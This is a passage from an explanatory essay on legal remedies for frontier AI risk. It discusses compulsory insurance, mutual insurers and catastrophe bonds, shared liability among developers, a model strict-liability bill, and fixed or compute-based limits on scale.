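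The surcharge was a proxy for the risk of extinction, but it fell when ordinary accidents did. A developer could therefore lower it without doing anything about extinction risk, and research on that risk would not lower it. Weil's formula avoids this problem by keeping *N* separate from the harms people sue over, but it requires someone to estimate *N*.

### Making developers buy insurance

Weil's package would require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. A regulator would decide how much harm a system could do, and the developer could go ahead only if an insurer agreed to cover that amount at a price the developer could afford. This helps where a developer trusts its own safeguards too easily, because the decision would also depend on an insurer that loses money if it underestimates the risk.

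Compulsory insurance can only work alongside liability. Weil and Arnold made this point in 2025 in comments on a report for California's government, which had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs. An insurer pays only what its customer owes, so a harm nobody can sue over adds nothing to the premium. On its own, compulsory insurance would not change the frontier system's 24 of thinly spread harm or its 50 of extinction risk.

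The standard objection to insurance is moral hazard, meaning that insured companies may take less care. Trout finds that the evidence depends on the kind of accident. Studies of frequent, minor pollution found that insurance helped little or made companies less careful. For oil spills and leaking storage tanks, companies with insurance appear to have become safer. Insurers take the trouble to inspect when a claim could be huge, and insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US reactors, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

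Trout therefore argues against a broad insurance requirement with low coverage limits, which would mostly cover routine accidents. Trout prefers a law that applies only to a few leading developers and only to the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. It would also ban "pure captives," insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself, because then no outsider bears the risk. Trout would like a single specialized insurer, because if several compete, rivals of an insurer that pays for safety research will soon offer its safer customers a lower price.

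The best insurer might be a mutual, which its policyholders own. Nearly all the well-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, know the industry and can shame a careless colleague. Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier AI companies form one, as nuclear operators did with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and use it to fund safety research that no single company would pay for. But the members would also be racing one another, and they might prefer low premiums and lenient inspections. Trout and colleagues reply that the mutual should be independent enough to check any single member and should work closely with traditional insurers.

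The weak point is the amount of money available. Adding $20 billion of cover to a developer's own $50 billion lowers the unpaid share of a $1 trillion disaster from 95 percent to only 93 percent. Catastrophe bonds could raise more. Investors put money into a trust and receive a high rate of interest, and if a defined disaster happens, the money is used to pay claims. This cover is expensive because investors have to deposit the whole sum in advance, and such bonds supply only about half a percent of the cyber insurance market.

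Trout and colleagues doubt that the interest rate would also reflect how dangerous investors think AI is, as some people hope, because investors know much less than the developers, and somebody would still have to assess the risk before selling the bond. The rate would not reflect the risk of extinction at all, because an investor who expects to be dead if the bond fails has no reason to ask for extra interest.

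Insurers may also misjudge a danger that has never occurred. Trout's case studies suggest that they price known dangers fairly well even when data are scarce, as with nuclear accidents, but do badly with dangers they haven't thought of, such as large-scale terrorism before the September 11 attacks. After the attacks, they began to model terrorism and got better at pricing it. Insurers have at least already thought of AI disasters.

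### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman's proposal for shared liability would raise the missing money from the other frontier developers. Each would contribute in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from factors such as computing power and AI revenue. American deposit insurance already uses a formula in a similar way to set banks' charges.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion causes a $1 trillion disaster, and its competitors can pay $650 billion between them. Their payment cuts the unpaid share of the harm from 95 percent to 30. The responsible developer still loses only $50 billion, so its reason to limit its scale is hardly any stronger. But its competitors now have $650 billion at stake in its behavior. Friedman would add an antitrust exemption to the law so that developers could agree on audits and safety standards without fear of prosecution.

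The arrangement also makes growth a little more expensive for every company, because one that doubles its computing power takes on a larger share of the cost of its rivals' disasters. This is roughly a charge on scale, but the amount also depends on how dangerous the other companies are.

Critics can object that a company will be more careless if its rivals pay for its mistakes. Friedman answers that the others should pay nothing until the responsible company has spent all it can. That company would then be in the same position as it is today, when the public bears the excess. But he thinks it might be unwise to bankrupt a developer that was about to make an important safety discovery, or whose staff and models might end up with a less scrupulous buyer. In such cases the rivals could pay sooner and treat the money as a loan.

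The harder problem is whether competitors can monitor each other well enough. Nuclear operators run similar reactors and don't compete to invent a better one, but AI companies guard their methods and would be very reluctant to let a rival's inspector in. Like every remedy that relies on lawsuits, shared liability also takes effect only after a court has found somebody liable.

### A strict-liability bill

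The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a bill in July 2026 that would make such findings easier. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model for state legislatures. A frontier developer would be liable for catastrophic harm however careful it had been, and it could not defend itself by arguing that the AI had acted on its own. "Catastrophic" would mean any of the following:

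- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury or illness for at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within a year.

Victims could seek compensation for the whole loss from any developer that helped build the model. Developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes. Contracts that pushed the cost onto other businesses would be void.

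The bill also counts deaths and injuries from separate incidents if a single developer's models cause them within twelve months. If courts accepted that a developer's chatbots had caused 100 suicides in a year, the families could sue without proving negligence. Some harms that reach people one at a time could then become paid harm. The cutoff is oddly abrupt, though, because with 99 deaths every family would be back under the ordinary rules.

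For disasters, the bill would make the most difference when the damage exceeds $1 billion but isn't more than the developer can pay. Above that, victims would win a judgment that the company couldn't pay in full, and the bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance. The bill would do nothing about the risk of extinction.

The institute argues that even careful frontier development is highly dangerous, and that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is locked inside the companies (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). Others would keep fault as the test but make it easier to prove. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts adapt a rule from product cases, in which the way a product failed can be evidence of a defect. That would help victims, but a developer that took reasonable care would still owe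 nothing for growing too large. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), the law professor Kyle Logue bases his test on who can reduce the remaining risk and who can insure it. Frontier developers can clearly reduce it, but nobody can insure the largest disasters, which is a reason to combine the bill with one of the insurance schemes.

The definition of a frontier developer may also become outdated. The draft covers a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations and controls a model capable of catastrophic harm. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The bill's text applies the test to the company, so one very large run would bring all of its dangerous models under the law. The institute's summary applies the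 test to each model, which would exclude many of them. Under either reading, the law would not cover a newcomer that trained a dangerous model below the threshold.

### Limits that stay where they are

All these remedies try to make developers pay, but they leave most of the harm from the frontier system unpaid. The alternative is to limit scale directly and not relax the limit when safety improves. A developer at such a limit can't offset a safety gain by scaling up, so people keep all of it. A legal limit on capability had this effect in Trammell's model.

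A limit doesn't have to be very accurate to help. The best scale for the general agent is 5 units, but any limit between 2 and 8 is better than letting the developer choose 8. For the frontier system, any limit below 8 is an improvement, whatever the risk of extinction turns out to be. A charge, by contrast, could be useless or ruinous if the estimate behind it were wrong by a factor of ten.

The main drawback of a fixed limit is that it also blocks expansion that has become worthwhile. If later safety work cut the general agent's total harm from 50 to 10 per unit, its best scale would be 9, and a limit of 5 would waste 80 a year, about a fifth of what the product could be worth. The law could have a regulator review the limit at set times, as in the scheme for staged approval. The review would have to consider every kind of harm, not just the developer's own bills.

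A limit that rises whenever safeguards improve is different. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt "common limits" on their models, and cross each one only when they have become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behavior, Kaplan reports. This would stop a company from racing ahead of its safeguards, which is a substantial benefit. But it would also let companies build something more capable each time monitoring improved, so it would make offsetting a rule. Whether that is harmless depends on how much unpaid harm remains at each step, which monitoring may or may not reduce.

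Any limit also has to be set on something measurable. Pachocki suggested a model's "loss," which measures how badly it predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make the model much more capable.

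Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit how companies use their computing power. In their example, research on new capabilities falls from 66 percent of a company's computing to 20 percent, and serving customers takes 51 percent. The limit targets the kind of scale where the race does the most damage, and companies could still sell the models they already have. However, because the limit is a share of computing rather than a fixed amount, a company that acquired 3.3 times as much computing could do as much capabilities research as before.

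Companies would have to log what every chip was doing, and they would have strong reasons to label capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand such mislabeling. They think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent, which is small compared with the range of limits that would do some good. The audits would cover only companies that a government could compel to keep the logs. Weil thinks a worldwide ban on the most powerful systems would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce, and a strict limit in one country would face the same problem if developers elsewhere kept growing.
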